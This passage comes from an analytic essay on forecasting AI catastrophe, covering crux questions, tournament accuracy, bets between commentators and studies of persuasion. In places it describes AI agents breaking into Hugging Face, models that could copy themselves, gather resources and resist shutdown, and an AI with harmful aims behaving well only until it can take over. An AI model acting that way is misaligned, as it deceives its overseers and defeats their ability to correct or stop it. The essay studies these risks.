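Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the question should reduce the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. The 5% comes from their logarithmic measure. Weighting the last two gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, a slightly smaller reduction. Blake and Yael would also interpret the finding differently, since Yael's figures imply that it is about 1.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, and Blake's imply only 1.1 times. Blake would update less than the median sceptic, who would go from 0.10% to 1%.

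Five per cent is small, and there is a mathematical reason why cruxes have so little effect. To illustrate how informative their better questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues describe two forecasters, one at 25% and one at 1%, who each have a crux with a 20% chance of happening. Suppose the crux is the same event for both. If it happens, the worried forecaster falls to 6.2% and the sceptical one rises to 3.37%, so they nearly agree. If it doesn't, they move to 29.7% and 0.41%. The expected gap is therefore 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, or 24 points, the same as at the start.

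The same would happen with other numbers. A consistent person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If two people use the same weights, the average of their future gaps can't be smaller than their present gap. A near-term question can be expected to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely its possible answers are. The *AI 2027* team and the normal-technology writers found in 2025 that they hardly disagreed about the near future, so it would have been surprising to find a near-term question that could be expected to close much of the gap between them.

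But an expectation is only an average. The two forecasters in the example have a one-in-five chance of ending up within three points of each other, which may justify the effort of finding out.

The project includes a real case like this. The median participant in each group gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about alignment would accept some theoretical solution to it. If that happened, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, much closer to the sceptics' estimate, which wouldn't change.

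Six questions had no value to the median person in either group. They included two that people spend a lot of time arguing about: whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year, and whether the government would require companies to test AI before releasing it.

These measurements depend on people knowing what would change their minds, and they often don't. Rosenberg and colleagues asked concerned participants how likely a catastrophe would be after two escalating disasters caused by AI. The median answer was 37% when participants spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. Several also changed their estimates because governments had started paying attention to AI, although they had mostly not expected particular policies to change those estimates much. Nobody forecast what they would think if several cruxes came true together, so the 5% for one question doesn't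 show the combined effect of a dozen.

### Whether the best crux has come true

The finding about dangerous abilities requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models can make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help, can get the resources they need, and can resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The evidence must come from real conditions or from tests that closely imitate them.

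The agents that broke into Hugging Face partly fit this description, but accounts of the attack don't establish that they could have spread copies of themselves and survived a determined effort to switch them off. In October, METR still thought that Anthropic's models posed a low risk mainly because their abilities were limited. The crux therefore appears unmet, with four years left.

People may also disagree about when the condition is met. Resisting shutdown could mean paying several cloud companies to run spare copies, or hiding inside a secured data centre, which is much harder. One sceptic pointed out that a model might have all three abilities "only barely", or have them and never use them.

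A positive finding would not necessarily bring people together either. Blake and Yael would end up 30 points apart instead of 23. The question narrows their expected gap only because both think the finding probably won't happen, and its absence would reassure Yael. A few concerned participants said even a positive finding would reassure them a little, because it would mean evaluators were good enough to catch the problem.

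Another of the project's cruxes was whether, by 2030, AI would supply the key pieces of a solution to one of several famous problems, including the unsolved Millennium problems. The sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned group did, with median forecasts of 20% and 10%. It has almost certainly happened, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should qualify unless Claude's part in it was smaller than it appears.

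The participants had said in advance that this would hardly matter to them. The median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's medians were 20% and about 24%, so if anything they expected it to make them slightly less worried. These were ten-minute forecasts, and some participants may have reacted more strongly when the news came. But it makes sense that they gave the question a low value, because a proof shows what AI can do but provides little evidence about whether people can control it.

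### Forecasts and bets that have come due

The 2022 tournament offers something closer to a track record, since 38 of its 172 questions now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
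| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give a combined ratio of about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' picture of AI. But language models improved faster than people expected, and that one surprise affected all four answers, so the evidence is much weaker than 65 suggests.

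On other subjects, the experts greatly overestimated progress. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups performed about equally well.

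Their accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so we can learn very little about whom to trust on extinction from who was right about 2024. This may be because the questions were a poor test of insight. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Both rules do well when most questions are about slow trends or unlikely events, but the dispute over AI is about whether to expect a break in the trend.

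Because the worried experts and the superforecasters scored equally, neither side can dismiss the other as generally bad at forecasting. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

Christiano and Yudkowsky, who both worry about AI, also made a kind of bet on the olympiad. In late 2021, they were arguing about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps, and they looked for something on which their predictions differed. Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Yudkowsky had therefore assigned at least twice as much probability as Christiano to the gold-level results of July 2025, which should slightly raise confidence in his sense of how fast AI progresses. The results have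 no direct bearing on whether training will produce the wrong goals, the premise he relies on most.

Marcus and Brundage's bet on ten hard tasks runs until the end of 2027. Marcus offered odds of ten to one, so the bet made sense for Brundage if he thought AI had a better than 9% chance of doing eight of them. He could therefore have been right to take the bet even if he loses. If Brundage wins, Marcus will have been seriously wrong about AI's abilities, but he could still argue that people can control it.

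Anyone betting on human extinction has to be paid in advance, because nobody can collect afterwards. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. If Caplan wins, Yudkowsky can still consistently say that the danger was real and the date was wrong.

### Why a safe record may not settle it

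Caplan's bet illustrates a general difficulty in settling the dispute with evidence. The Threat view is about what happens once AI is strong enough to defeat people, and every year of good behavior so far has come before that point. An AI with harmful aims might behave well for only as long as it had to. Only a successful takeover would prove the Threat view beyond doubt, and by then it would be too late to use the evidence.

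Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and believes that weak systems will certainly behave well whether or not one is coming. By Bayes' rule, a perfect record should leave their estimate at 20%, however long it is, because good behaviour is equally likely either way. Suppose instead they believe there is a 50% chance of seeing serious misbehaviour from weaker systems first if a catastrophe is coming, and no chance of it otherwise. A clean record should then cut their estimate to about 11%.

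People who hold the Tool view have a good reply to anyone in the first position. If no safe record could weaken a belief, collecting safe records doesn't test it, and the believer can't treat misbehaviour as confirmation either. Anyone who takes an agent's break-in, such as the Hugging Face attack, as evidence that a catastrophe is more likely must also take a year without break-ins as at least slight evidence that it is less likely.

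The concerned participants in 2023 narrowly passed this test. Their median would have fallen from 25% to 22.78% if no evaluator had found the three dangerous abilities by 2030. They thought seven years without such a finding would be weak evidence, which is a coherent position for people who expect most of the danger to come from later systems.

The same demand applies to the Tool view. Its holders can explain almost any single incident as a failure of ordinary security, and each explanation may be correct. They need to say how many such failures, or what kind, would persuade them that ordinary security isn't enough. Many of the sceptics did this, saying that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. Their median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion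 of damage. Some people will find even the higher figure surprisingly low.

Precautions make the record even harder to interpret. One sceptic cited the Y2K bug as an example of needless alarm. Many people had feared it would crash the world's computers on 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong that day, but programmers had spent years fixing the bug. If AI companies take great care and nothing terrible happens, one side can say the danger was imaginary and the other can say the care worked.

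Comparing groups that took different precautions can help show whether the precautions prevented harm, which a record of harms alone can't. Hospitals, banks and countries fixed the Y2K bug with different degrees of care, so researchers can check whether the less careful ones suffered more. They could similarly compare AI companies that have strict controls with those that have loose ones.

Researchers could also test the claim that safety won't carry over to stronger systems. They would take the methods that kept one generation of models under control and apply them unchanged to the next, with both sides predicting the result beforehand. If the methods kept working over several large increases in ability, it would be harder to insist that they must fail at the next one. Control would be harder to call an ordinary engineering problem if they worked less well each time. The test would be useful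 because the two sides expect different results, but neither result would be conclusive, since the step to an AI that could win against humans might be larger than any before it.

### When people change their minds

People do change their minds about AI, but usually only about part of the question. In November 2026, Patel brought forward his date for superintelligence because of advances in mathematics. Such advances had been nearly worthless as a crux in the 2023 project, but that project was asking about catastrophe rather than dates. Christiano has become more alarmed, while Kapoor and Narayanan have lost some of their trust in companies but kept the rest of their view.

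Scholars who have worked with their opponents describe something similar. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* draws on 29 people from 13 projects. They rarely gave up their theories, but many came away with a better idea of when each theory holds. One team discovered that its conflict with its rivals came partly from a choice it had made in analysing its data. One participant said of people's minds that "they just open them a little wider". These scholars had finished their projects, and those who abandoned theirs might be less positive. The participants also had an advantage over people who argue about AI takeover, because they could design and run an experiment together.

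In the 2023 project, some participants changed their estimates for reasons that had little to do with new facts. One sceptic lowered their estimate after working out that the project's definition of economic collapse implied the death of at least 85% of humanity. A concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, though they were no less worried about losing control.

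Another sceptic began with a forecast of 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. On a call, this person guessed there was about a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. The sceptic then realised that someone who expects to be more worried later should be more worried now, and raised the estimate tenfold on the spot, without any argument about AI. The final figure was 0.0001%, a hundred times the original but still one in a million.

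Newcomers to the debate change their minds more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes. Before and after the event, 89 people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded.

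| How much people already knew | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%, which exaggerates the change because people could choose only from seven broad ranges. The average rose by about six points, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. The change in the experts' row comes from two people who lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who come to a talk with such a title aren't typical, and that some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk.

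An experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Describing AI in human terms had a negligible immediate effect on readers' views, but texts explicitly about AI's risks changed those views within a single session. By contrast, the AI experts in Field's survey barely changed their answers after reading short warnings.

Before the Harvard event, people who knew a lot about the subject and people who knew little gave similar estimates, but afterwards the newcomers were more worried than the experts. Bayes' rule would predict roughly this difference. An argument is new evidence only to someone who hasn't already taken it into account, so hearing it for the tenth time should change someone's mind much less than hearing it for the first. Persuading newcomers at one event therefore shows little about who is right, especially when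 they heard one side's best advocate and a moderator supplied the objections. A fairer experiment would send half of a similar audience to hear Narayanan instead, let both halves hear the other speaker a week later, and ask everyone for new estimates after six months.
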